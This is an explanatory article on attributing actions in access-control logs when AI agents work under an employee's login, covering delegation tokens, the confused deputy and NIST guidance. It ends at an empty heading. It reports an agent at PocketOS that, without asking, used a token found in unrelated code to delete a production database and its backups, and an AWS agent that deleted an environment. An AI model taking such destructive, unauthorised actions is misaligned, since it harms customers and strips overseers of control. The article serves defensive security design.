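# Human and machine actions in enterprise access control: who acted when an AI agent uses a person's login

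## How an organisation's systems decide who is acting

Access control is the practice of deciding who may use a computer system and what each user may do in it. An organisation gives an account to every person and program that needs access, checks that any person or program trying to use an account is entitled to it, and logs what each account does. Security staff and auditors read the log to find out who did what. Companies now run AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer. Many agents work under an employee's login, so the log shows the employee's name beside actions the employee may not have chosen or seen.

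How serious that problem is depends on what a system checks when it receives a command. Deleting a database table is a convenient example because it involves all the usual access-control mechanisms.

### From the keyboard to the log

Suppose Maria, a database administrator at a mail-order company, wants to remove a table of old orders. The company keeps its data in PostgreSQL, a widely used free database program. She opens a terminal on her laptop, connects to the database server and types DROP TABLE orders_old.

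To connect, she needs an account, which is a record on the server with a name and a set of permissions. PostgreSQL's *Client Authentication*, a chapter of the program's manual, explains that the connecting program states which database user name it wants. That name can be unrelated to the one Maria used to log in to her laptop, because the database keeps its own list of users. Her command therefore involves two accounts, and the company is responsible for knowing that both are hers.

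The requester then backs up its claim to a name with a credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or an access token (a short digital pass that identifies the requester and what they may do). Authentication is the check of that credential. If it succeeds, the server opens a session, a period of connection during which it treats every command as coming from the same user. The PostgreSQL manual describes authentication as establishing whether "the client application (or the user who runs the client application)" may connect. The server cannot tell those two apart, because a correct password shows only that someone or something on the other end has the password.

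Authorisation then determines what the named account may do. According to PostgreSQL's manual page for *DROP TABLE*, a table can be deleted only by its owner, the owner of its schema (the named group of tables to which it belongs) or a superuser (an account exempt from nearly all permission checks). If Maria's account owns the table, she can delete it, which also removes its indexes, rules, triggers and constraints. She has to add the word CASCADE only if a view or another table's foreign key refers to the table. PostgreSQL does not check why she wants the table gone or whether she meant a different one.

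Logging comes last, and the company has to switch it on. Under the default settings that PostgreSQL documents, the server records no successful statements, and each line it does write begins with only a time and a process number. An administrator who wants more can turn on logging for statements that change the structure of the database, and can add the user, database and application names to the start of each line. The entry for Maria's command would then look like this:

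`2026-12-03 16:14:07.318 UTC [48213] maria@shop/psql LOG: statement: DROP TABLE orders_old;`

The name "maria" comes from authentication. The application name "psql", which refers to PostgreSQL's command-line program, is less reliable because the connecting program supplies it and can give any short string. The server can also log the connecting machine's address, a session number and the original identity that the authentication method used, which sometimes differs from the database user name. These details describe the connection but don't show who composed the command.

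### Controls for people and controls for programs

A database stores both "maria" and "nightly_backup" as names with permissions. The organisation using the database separates accounts for people from accounts for programs (service accounts), and applies further controls according to the category. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Control | Account for a person | Account for a program |
|---|---|---|
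| Start | Hiring procedure confirms who the person is and what the job requires | A developer or administrator requests the account for a stated purpose |
| Login | Password and a second factor, such as a code on a phone | Key or token, stored where the program can read it |
| Upkeep | Training, for instance in spotting fraudulent emails | Key rotation, the regular replacement of old keys with new ones |
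| Who answers for it | The person | A named owner |
| After misuse | Warning, discipline or dismissal | Withdrawal of the key, correction of the code |
| End | Leaving procedure closes the account | The owner retires the account with the program |

The controls in one column cannot replace those in the other. A backup program that starts at three in the morning cannot confirm a login on a phone, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on it. Maria needs no named owner, because her manager can ask her directly what she did. An account in the wrong column therefore has the wrong protection. A program that logs in as Maria has no key rotation and no owner on file, and the second factor she supplied at nine in the morning covers whatever the program does in her session all day. Sorting accounts correctly matters more as organisations accumulate non-human identities, the industry's term for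 accounts, keys and tokens that belong to software.

### One session, one actor

Both columns rest on the assumption, seldom spelled out in the procedures, that each session has one actor. For a personal account, the actor is the person named on it, who chose each command. For a service account, the actor is a program whose behaviour the developers fixed in advance, so the owner can explain that behaviour.

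The assumption goes back at least to the shared computers of the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". They chose the word for its legal associations with authority, liability and responsibility. More loosely, a principal is the party that a system takes to be making a request.

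Their scheme accounted for programs by labelling every process that results from a user's login with that user's principal. The user "assumes accountability for the actions of an executing program". If Maria runs a borrowed routine and it corrupts a file, it does so under her name and she answers for it.

In Saltzer and Schroeder's account, people and principals need not match one to one. A user with access to valuable data might log in under a second principal, one without that access, when doing unrelated work. This follows from their principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also imagined a principal that a committee could use only if all its members agreed. Each of these arrangements still makes one party accountable for a session, even if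 that party is a committee. They saw a weakness in systems that grant access to whoever presents a valid ticket. The guard in such a system has no information about how the requester got the ticket, so it is hard to establish who is accountable. Many modern access tokens work this way.

Ten years later the Department of Defense (1985) made individual accountability a formal requirement in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. The standard grades computer systems by how far they can be trusted with classified and other sensitive information. It requires audit records that let investigators trace actions affecting security "to the responsible party", in the singular. From class C2 upwards, a system must identify each user uniquely and be able to tie that identity to every auditable action the user takes. Each record must show the date and time, the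 user, the type of event, whether it succeeded and, for a deletion, the object deleted. Maria's log line lacks only an explicit mark of success. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, a companion to the standard, repeats the objective that systems handling sensitive information "must assure individual accountability".

The Orange Book also mentions software that acts for people. Its general description of a secure system refers to authorised individuals "or processes operating on their behalf", and from class B1 upwards such a process may not have a higher clearance than its user. However, the required contents of an audit record include the user but not the process.

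For a long time, it was a sensible simplification to assume that the owner of a login had carried out every action taken with it. A text editor or a script does what the person who started it asked for, and a person whose script deleted the wrong table could have read the script first. The assumption sometimes failed, as when colleagues shared a password or a thief used one, but organisations could treat those cases as breaches of the rules without changing the rules.

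### What an AI agent is

An AI agent combines a language model with a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness. The language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that produces text in response to its input. It cannot delete anything by itself. The harness gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. This continues until the model writes that the task is finished or someone stops it.

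The harness is an ordinary process with the permissions of the account that started it. If Maria started it on her laptop, it runs as Maria and can read any file she can, including one that contains her database password.

Unlike a script, an agent runs commands that nobody wrote down beforehand. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as working from broad instructions and trying several routes to a goal in ways that are hard to predict. The post warns that agents with wide enough access may delete entire datasets or codebases. Even if Maria reads her agent's instructions carefully, she won't know which commands it will run.

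When an employee works with an AI model, her part in the work can be large or very small. The model may suggest DROP TABLE orders_old in a chat window, and she copies it into the terminal. A harness may show her each command and wait for her approval. She may approve whole classes of commands in advance and only glance at the output. Or she may tell an agent to clear out unused tables and leave it to run hundreds of commands overnight, including a DROP TABLE that she learns about afterwards. If the agent uses her database login, the server receives the same user name and credential in every case and writes the same kind of log entry. The application name may differ if the developer of the agent's tools chose to set it.

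Something close to the last case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a company that supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, which draws on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, the coding agent Cursor was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and doing a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026) says that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, instead of stopping to ask, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. It searched the company's code, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used the token to send Railway a single request. Within nine seconds, the request deleted the production database, which customers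 depended on, and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

A rule about table owners, like the one Maria's command had to satisfy, would not have stopped the agent, because it removed the storage underneath the database. Access depended on possession of the token. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in ticket systems, and NIST describes the same weakness in static keys and bearer tokens (tokens that work for anyone who holds them), which do not prove identity. A log that relies on such a token can show which account the token belongs to, but not who found it in a file and used it.

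### Whom the log should name

The entry for 02:14 names Maria. It is correct in the sense that her credential opened the session, and it would satisfy an Orange Book auditor about as well as the afternoon entry. But she did not choose the command. The NIST post argues that agents running commands with a user's authorisation undermine non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an action. Maria can now credibly deny the deletion. A colleague who typed a destructive command by hand can also credibly deny it by blaming an agent. This is arguably worse for the company because it weakens the log as evidence even about people who never use an agent.

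An entry that named only the agent would be incomplete too, because it would hide Maria's request to remove unused tables. It would also put the event in the column for programs, where a named owner is supposed to be able to explain what the program did. The owner of a backup script can point to the line of code responsible, but the owner of an agent has, at best, a record of the instruction and the text the model produced while carrying it out.

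Standards bodies are working on log entries that would show both the user and the agent. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asked industry for advice on a demonstration project. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary of the plan, lists among the project's topics linking an agent's actions to a non-human entity in the logs and linking user identities to agents. That would require systems to support delegation, in which a service sees both the user and whoever acts for the user. In a March comment to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, wrote of the need to establish how agents' actions "can be attributed to responsible parties". The plural may just be habitual phrasing, but it fits this case better than the Orange Book's singular. Besides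 Maria and the agent, an entry could arguably name the administrator who allowed agents to use staff logins and the company that supplied the model. The log line has one field for the user, and there is still no settled answer on what it should contain when an agent ran the command.

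## Coding agents that run under a developer's login

A coding agent is an AI agent that can read and edit program files, run tests and give commands to a computer. Cursor, the agent that deleted the PocketOS database, is one. Many developers run a coding agent on their own laptop, where it uses their account and doesn't need its own.

### What the agent inherits

Tom, a developer at Maria's company, opens a terminal and types the name of a coding agent. The shell, the program that reads what he types, starts the agent's harness as a new process, and the operating system marks that process with Tom's user number. Every command the harness runs becomes another process with the same number. When one of these processes tries to open a file, the operating system checks the number against the file's permissions and allows whatever it would allow Tom. It has no separate category for processes directed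 by a language model.

When the harness starts, the shell also gives it a copy of its environment variables, which are named values that programs use as settings. Developers often put keys and passwords in them to keep those secrets out of the code, so an agent can read the secrets without breaking into anything. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the PC instead and leaked live passwords.

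Tom's home directory holds more secrets, including the private key that logs him in to servers, the settings for the company's cloud provider, and perhaps a database password. Command-line programs look for such files in fixed places and use them without prompting him. PostgreSQL's client, for instance, reads a password from a file called .pgpass if the user has one. An agent that runs the client therefore connects as Tom, even if the password never enters the language model's context.

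Cloud providers usually require developers to log in through a browser with a second factor. After Tom does this, the provider's command-line program stores a temporary access token on his disk and reuses it until it expires, often hours later. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), the token may belong to a role, a named set of permissions that many employees can take on. If Tom logs in at nine and the agent deletes a server at eleven, AWS receives a valid token for a role that Tom is allowed to use, and it logs the role and the name of Tom's session.

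Agents that run elsewhere can inherit access too. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, summarised data that the company Nudge Security collected from its customers' systems. Employees there build agents inside sales databases, project trackers and automation tools. Some of those platforms give the agent its own account, but the agent often uses its creator's key or a standing permission that the creator granted by clicking "allow". As Nudge Security put it, "Your logs show the employee, not the agent". The agent runs on the platform's computers, so security software on company laptops doesn't detect it, and its access may stay the same after its creator moves to another job.

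### Typing, approving and being away

As with Maria's table, the server's log entry is the same whether Tom typed a command the agent suggested, approved it, or was away when the agent ran it. The cases differ in what he did and in what evidence remains on his laptop.

If a developer copies a suggestion from a chat window and runs it in his own shell, the agent never touches the server, and only the chat records the model's contribution. Amazon's retail business had an incident of this type in early 2026. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied press reports that AI-written code had caused a run of outages on its shopping site, and attributed the incident to user error. Fortune (2026) noted that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes"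 as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Both descriptions can be true of the incident Amazon acknowledged, because an engineer who acts on bad advice from an AI tool has made a user error and also an AI-assisted change. He still saw the command and could have checked it, so the log can be read in the usual way, as a record of what the named person chose to do.

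Approving a command takes less work from Tom, who only presses a key. Only a record on the laptop, if the harness keeps one, can show that he saw the command. The displayed text may also not make clear what will happen, since a one-line command can start a script that deletes forty files. How much a keypress should count for is a large question, especially as people who face many prompts start to approve them without reading.

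In the last case, Tom has switched the prompts off or approved a whole class of commands in advance, and the agent works alone. He hasn't seen the command. The best evidence of what he wanted is the instruction he typed at the start, and the best evidence of what happened is the harness's transcript. Both are usually stored on his laptop in files that belong to his user account, so either he or the agent could edit them.

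### NIST's case against shared credentials and local accounts

NIST's 2026 post on these arrangements draws on public comments about its concept paper and on talks with companies that build and use agents. In it, NIST criticises two practices that are easy to confuse.

In credential sharing, an employee gives the agent a password or key. NIST calls this "a bad idea in all contexts", whether the credential is shared with a person or an agent. Access control creates accountability by checking who is attempting a transaction and what they are permitted to do, and a shared credential defeats the identity check. NIST expects the most trouble where firms depend on non-repudiation, as in financial transactions and the exchange of health information.

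The other habit is to run the agent locally under the user's account, as Tom does, without handing over a secret. NIST accepts that this is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally. But it objects that the agent can impersonate the user, so its actions appear to a service as Tom's, and that the agent has broad access whatever its task. The company also finds it hard to keep a central register of agents that start and stop on laptops, and developers who work this way tend to leave long-lived keys in local files.

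A log shows that Tom's key was used. This proves that Tom acted only if he alone controls the key, which is why either habit undermines non-repudiation. Credential sharing gives other people control of the key. With a local agent, the key never leaves Tom's laptop, but he is no longer the only one who can decide to use it, and NIST points to actions that an agent takes without the user's full understanding or consent. The log can then establish only that the command came from Tom's account, probably on his laptop.

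The second statement was arguably never quite true, since malicious software also runs as the user and investigators have always had to allow for it. But coding agents make denial easier. A developer who blamed malicious software had to say how it got there, and investigators could look for it, whereas a developer who blames a coding agent only has to point to a program that the company pays for and that he uses every day.

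The company could make staff accountable in writing for everything their agents do, much as Saltzer and Schroeder held users accountable for the programs they ran. That would settle accountability but would not improve attribution, which the company also needs, if only to decide whether to retrain Tom or reconfigure the agent.

### The Cost Explorer outage

The best-documented dispute over an agent with an engineer's permissions concerns Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour AWS outage the previous December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set-up in which the service ran.

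The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same access. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, as they normally would have. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Employees linked the second outage to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer.

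In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event had affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The cause was a misconfigured role, which Amazon argued could lead to the same problem with a non-AI tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told the trade publication The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon also called the report of a second AWS incident entirely false, and later told the news site GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

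Stripped of the argument about blame, the two accounts of December have a good deal in common:

- An outage hit Cost Explorer in a single region, in mainland China.
- An engineer was working with Kiro at the time.
- The engineer's permissions determined how much damage was possible, and they were wide enough for an outage.
- AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production (the live systems that customers use) only after the event.

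Amazon's rebuttal neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. It describes the interruption as "brief" but gives no duration.

Amazon's central argument is about what would have happened without the agent, and one can test it by imagining an engineer with the same role working by hand. She too could have deleted the environment without anyone's approval, and the outage would presumably have been just as long. Amazon is right about all of this. A role that lets its holder destroy a production system by mistake is a flaw no matter who holds it, and narrower permissions would have stopped both Kiro and the engineer.

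It is much less certain that she would have chosen to delete the environment. Engineers sometimes rebuild a faulty system from scratch, but one who knew that customers were using this system would have had reason to look for a smaller repair first or ask a colleague. Companies rely on that restraint more than their access rules suggest. Many employees hold permissions that they never use, and these do no harm until a person or an agent tries them. NIST describes agents that probe several routes to a goal, which is a reason to expect agents to try such permissions more often. Amazon said that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools. That statement is some evidence, but the company has not published the mistake rates that would let outsiders check it.

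The "user error" that Amazon identifies is in the configuration of a role. Whoever configured the role may not be the engineer who used it, and neither of them necessarily chose the deletion. The engineer's mistake was approving the deletion if Kiro asked for permission, or trusting the agent with that role if he had turned the prompts off. Amazon described Kiro's default setting but didn't state which setting was in force, and the employee's remark about a lack of intervention suggests that the agent was working alone. The outage therefore supports Amazon's account of how far the damage could spread, but not its stronger claim that the presence of AI tools was a coincidence.

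Peer review is a standard protection against human mistakes, so The Decoder seems unfair to Amazon in suggesting that the new safeguards, which also included staff training, fit poorly with a diagnosis of user error. The rule's scope is more open to question. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the review applies when an agent gains access to production. A rule against approving one's own sensitive changes does little if an engineer can approve what his own agent has written.

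### How common the practice is

NIST calls both habits common but doesn't say how common. Most available figures come from companies that sell access management products, and those figures measure several different things.

The highest figure comes from *AI has the keys, and organizations are paying the price* (2026), which the password-manager company Dashlane released on 19 November. It reports that 72% of businesses had a security incident in the past year related to AI agents' credentials or access. The company's report, *Misplaced Trust*, is based on a survey of 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 knowledge workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and France. An "incident" related to access could be anything from a key in the wrong file to a deleted database, and a business can have one without letting any agent use an employee's login. The figure therefore shows that trouble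 with agents' access is widespread, but gives little idea of how many agents work under a person's name.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, asked about sharing more directly. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 16% of users shared login credentials and passwords with AI tools, which included chatbots and writing assistants as well as agents. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found that 21% of organisations governed agents' access with shared credentials or with service accounts that had broad permissions. Only 47% of the executives were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisation. This casts doubt on the 21% figure and similar survey estimates, because executives who cannot identify every agent cannot know how many use a colleague's password.

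A survey of 107 enterprises by the news outlet VentureBeat suggests a higher rate of credential sharing. According to AInauten's *The agent security gap*, a short summary of the results, only about a third of the enterprises gave every agent its own identity with limited permissions, and most agents still shared credentials. The difference from Okta's 21% probably comes more from the questions than from the companies, because Okta counted organisations by the controls they used, while VentureBeat's result concerns agents. Belfiore (2026), in *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?*, reported a study by the identity-security vendor Delinea in which 99.7% of IT leaders said their company had a formal policy on the data AI may use, but only 36% could always trace who had authorised a chatbot's access to sensitive data.

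Nudge Security's figures are useful because they come from records of which agents were running, not from opinions. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Markovic reports that these agents were spread over 15 platforms. However, one security company's customers may not be typical, and most of these agents are in business software. None of these figures includes coding agents on developers' laptops, which are the hardest to count because, as NIST points out, they appear in no central register.

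The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much they do. Suppose a developer keeps four agents running for an eight-hour day, and each runs one command a minute. They would run 1,920 commands under that developer's login, far more than anyone could read carefully. If agents worked on that scale under staff logins across a company, most log entries under an employee's name would record work the employee had never seen.

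### What a developer's machine can do about it

Companies can separate the agent from the developer in several ways without giving up local work. Some methods limit what the agent can do, and others change what investigators can learn afterwards.

| Remedy | Effect on permissions | Effect on the log |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, an enclosed area on the laptop in which the agent runs | The agent reaches only listed files and network addresses | None on the server, if the sandbox contains the developer's credential |
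| Separate system user for the agent | The agent loses access to the developer's private files | The laptop records the agent's user; the server records the owner of whatever credential it receives |
| Short-lived, narrow credential | The server refuses anything outside the task, and everything after expiry | The entry can include an identifier for that credential, even if the user name is the developer's |
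| Commit label, a note in the code's history that an agent took part | None | The code's history names the agent; server logs stay as they were |

A sandbox is often a container, which gives a program its own view of the disk and the network. Tom would let the agent see his project folder but not his home directory, where the keys are. NIST recommends containers for running code and terminal commands, together with a hardened harness that constrains the agent from the start. The protection depends on what Tom puts in the sandbox. At PocketOS the agent found its token in the company's code, so a sandbox containing that code would also have contained the token. A limit on network addresses could have blocked the request to Railway, unless the agent needed Railway for its task.

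Running the agent as a separate system user provides some of the same separation through an older mechanism, file permissions. Tom creates a second user on his laptop, such as "tom-agent", and starts the harness as that user. The permissions that keep Maria out of Tom's home directory then keep the agent out too. Tom has to set up the project so that both users can edit it, which is a nuisance, and he may be tempted to copy his cloud key to the new user to get something working. If he does, the cloud provider logs the agent's actions under Tom's name again. For the provider's log to name the agent, Tom needs a second account or role there, which usually only an administrator can create.

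The server enforces the limits on a narrow credential, so they hold even if Tom's laptop is poorly secured. Instead of his nine o'clock token, the agent might get one that can only read the test database for an hour. NIST notes that companies can issue such tokens under existing standards, and that some tokens require the holder to prove possession of a matching cryptographic key, which makes a stolen copy useless without the key. A narrow token would have been the remedy for the Cost Explorer outage, where the agent had a legitimate reason to be in the system but too much power there. However, NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A narrow token therefore achieves little if the agent can also read the file on the laptop that holds Tom's wide one, so the company also has to keep that file out of the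 agent's reach, with a sandbox or a separate user account.

Commit labels are a more limited way to identify an agent's work. When a developer saves a set of changes in Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, Git records a name and email address from the developer's settings. Some coding agents add a line to the commit message that names the agent as a co-author. Reviewers can then take the agent's involvement into account, and investigators have a place to start. The line is ordinary text, so Tom can delete it or an agent can omit it. It also covers only changes to code, so if the agent drops a database table directly, there is no commit to label.

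Password managers have begun to let an agent log in to its user's accounts without seeing the password. Lausson (2026), in *1Password a un plan pour laisser les agents IA accéder à vos*, described one such product, 1Password for Agents, launched on 22 October 2026. The agent has no password to paste into a file or leak, as Udinmwen's assistant did. Once logged in, though, it still uses the person's own account and permissions, and its actions are logged under that person's name.

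NIST's preferred solution goes further than any of these. It would give agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. In a comment under NIST's post, Atsign, a software company that sells a product that works this way, says the log would then show that "Alice's agent acted on Alice's authority" instead of just that Alice did it. Few laptops are set up like this because, according to Atsign, each of the bad habits was once the fastest way to get an agent working.

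## Acting as a user and acting on behalf of a user

A service can log that Alice's agent acted on Alice's authority only if the agent's request includes both names, and most requests include only one. In January 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published a standard way to include both, called RFC 8693. It extends OAuth, a framework that lets a person give a program access to an account without sharing the password.

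### Impersonation and delegation in RFC 8693

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation and delegation using two principals, A and B. When A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights in some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context", so a service that receives A's request treats it as coming from B. When B delegates to A, B gives A some of its rights, but A "still has its own identity separate from B", and the service can see that A is using those rights as B's representative.

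Impersonation in this sense is not necessarily deceptive. The company's login system may be set up to allow it, and can limit it to certain operations, a few minutes or a single use. Within those limits, the service cannot distinguish A from B. A principal that acts only for itself is neither impersonating nor acting by delegation.

To get either kind of token, a program sends a request to an authorisation server, the part of a login system that issues access tokens. The request must include a subject token, which represents the person on whose behalf the program is asking. It may also include an actor token, which represents the program that will act. Without an actor token, the program can only receive an impersonation token. If the request includes both, the server may issue a delegation token, which identifies both the person and the program, but the standard leaves that decision to the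 server and its policies.

The server must also determine whether this program may act for this person. The subject token can contain an entry called "may_act", which identifies a party that the person's login system allows to act for them. Jones and colleagues warn that a server should check which program is making the request, because otherwise anyone who steals one token can exchange it for others.

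### The same request with one name and with two

Suppose the mail-order company puts a small service in front of its database, and the service accepts access tokens instead of database passwords. At 02:14 Maria's clean-up agent asks the service to drop the table orders_old. If the agent is impersonating her, its token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "exp": 1796351400,
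  "scope": "tables.read tables.drop",
  "sub": "maria"
}
```

Each line is a claim, a named value that the authorisation server puts in the token and protects with a digital signature. The claims give the issuer, the audience (the service that should accept the token), the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 02:30 that morning), the permitted operations and the subject. A delegation token for the same request has one more claim, "act", for the actor:

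```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "exp": 1796351400,
  "scope": "tables.read tables.drop",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
}
```

With the impersonation token, the service can check whether Maria may drop the table and whether the token's scope covers it. It has no basis for a rule about agents. Its log entry would look like this:

`02:14:07 user=maria action=drop table=orders_old`

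With the delegation token, the service can also check whether the clean-up agent may drop tables, and whether it may do so for Maria in particular. The company could forbid all agents to drop tables in production, or require a second approval when an agent is the actor. The log entry gains a field:

`02:14:07 user=maria actor=cleanup-agent action=drop table=orders_old`

The extra name also lets administrators block the clean-up agent after an accident without blocking Maria's account. Under impersonation, hers is the only account they can block at the service. The longer entry's value as evidence in a dispute depends on who controlled each credential.

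### When one agent calls another

The clean-up agent might not drop tables itself. It might pass the job to a storage agent that another team runs, and the storage agent would then exchange the token it received for a new one. RFC 8693 records the sequence by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "cleanup-agent" }
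  }
}
```

(This example omits the other claims.) The outermost actor is making the current request, and the most deeply nested actor is the earliest. Maria remains the subject throughout, so an investigator can trace the request from the storage agent back to the clean-up agent and then to her.

Under the standard, the service must base its access decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can log the clean-up agent's name but must not refuse the request because of it.

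*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposal for using "act" more consistently, gives a sensible reason for caution about those names. The server issuing the newest token may have copied the earlier actors' names from the previous token without authenticating those actors itself.

But under this rule, an agent can get around its own limits by going through another agent. Suppose administrators let the storage agent drop tables for Maria but let the clean-up agent only read them. If the clean-up agent asks the storage agent to drop orders_old, the service checks Maria and the storage agent, finds that both have permission, and drops the table.

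The authorisation server is better placed to prevent this. When the storage agent exchanges its token, the server can refuse, or issue a new token with no more scope than the old one. RFC 8693 allows for narrower tokens but does not require them. McGuinness's proposal would let a company apply its own policy to earlier actors as well. Researchers have also designed tokens that can only lose permissions as agents pass them on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, describes systems that enforce this cryptographically.

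### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program in the storage agent's position a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that translated their Fortran programs into machine instructions, and they could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about its own use and wrote them to a file in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to that file. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

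The customer had no right to access that file but didn't break into anything. The compiler had two sets of permissions, the operators' and the customer's, and couldn't indicate which applied to a particular write. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records. Capabilities solve the compiler's problem, but like the similar tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder discussed, they give the guard little information about who is behind a request.

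An AI agent that serves a whole department through one powerful account is in much the same position as the compiler. If an intern asks it for the payroll file, the file server checks the agent's permissions, not the intern's, and releases the file. Even if every user is honest, the agent may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in the documents and emails it reads, an attack known as prompt injection.

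Impersonation would stop the intern from succeeding, because the file server would apply the intern's permissions. This advantage helps explain why engineers who want to avoid a confused deputy may end up hiding the agent. Delegation can give the same protection if the service checks the user as well as the agent.

### A logic for "agent for user"

Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic that can express such a check. It treats "this program for this user" as a compound principal with its own entry in the access rules. Its basic statements have the form "A says s", where s might be the request "drop orders_old".

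A principal A *speaks for* another principal B if a service may treat any statement from A as if B had made it. Maria's cryptographic key speaks for Maria, so the service accepts a request signed with that key as hers. Giving an agent the key in effect lets it speak for her in any request it signs.

*Quoting* is much weaker. "The agent quoting Maria says s" means only that the agent says that Maria says s. Any program can make such a statement, with or without her knowledge. An agent that adds a note to its request claiming to act for Maria is quoting her, and the service has no evidence beyond the agent's own claim.

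The relation *for* adds evidence of delegation. To express it, Abadi and colleagues introduced an imaginary delegation server, D, which confirms that A has delegated to B. If | stands for quoting and ∧ means that two principals make a statement jointly, then:

B for A = (B | A) ∧ (D | A)

A request comes from "B for A" only if both B and D attribute it to A. In OAuth, the authorisation server largely fills D's role. By signing the delegation token, it confirms that it has accepted the clean-up agent (B) as an actor for Maria (A), so the service no longer depends on the agent's claim.

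A compound principal such as "Cleanup-agent for Maria" is useful because an administrator can give it fewer rights than Maria has. Each operation has an access list of principals that may request it. A request succeeds if its principal is on the list or speaks for one that is. "Cleanup-agent for Maria" doesn't automatically speak for Maria, so an entry for Maria doesn't authorize the agent's requests. An administrator has to add a separate entry for the compound principal.

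A simple way to set those rights is to allow only what Maria's permissions and the agent's own limits have in common:

rights(agent for Maria) = rights(Maria) ∩ limits(agent)

The table works this out for five operations. The clean-up agent also serves the payroll team, so its own limits include the payroll tables.

| Operation | Maria | Clean-up agent's limits | Clean-up agent for Maria |
|---|---|---|---|
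| Read table sizes and dates of last use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rename a table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drop a table | Yes | No | No |
| Give another user access | Yes | No | No |
| Read the payroll tables | No | Yes | No |

Maria has four of these rights, and the agent acting for her has two. When the agent tries to drop orders_old at 02:14, the service refuses because the list for that operation has an entry for Maria but none for "cleanup-agent for Maria". The agent could instead rename the table to mark it for deletion and leave Maria to drop it in the morning. Renaming can break a program that uses the table, but Maria can undo it in seconds.

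The payroll row addresses Hardy's confused deputy problem. The agent can read the payroll tables when it works for someone on the payroll team, but Maria cannot use it to read them.

Limiting a program to the intersection of its own rights and its user's is too strict for some operations. Under this rule, Hardy's compiler could not have recorded its statistics, because the customer had no right to write to the statistics file. It would have had to write the statistics in its own name and the debugging output as "compiler for customer". An agent likewise needs its own authority for some work, such as saving a record of its own errors. Its harness has to choose the correct principal for each request, and a mistake can bring back the confused deputy problem.

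### Proposals for AI agents

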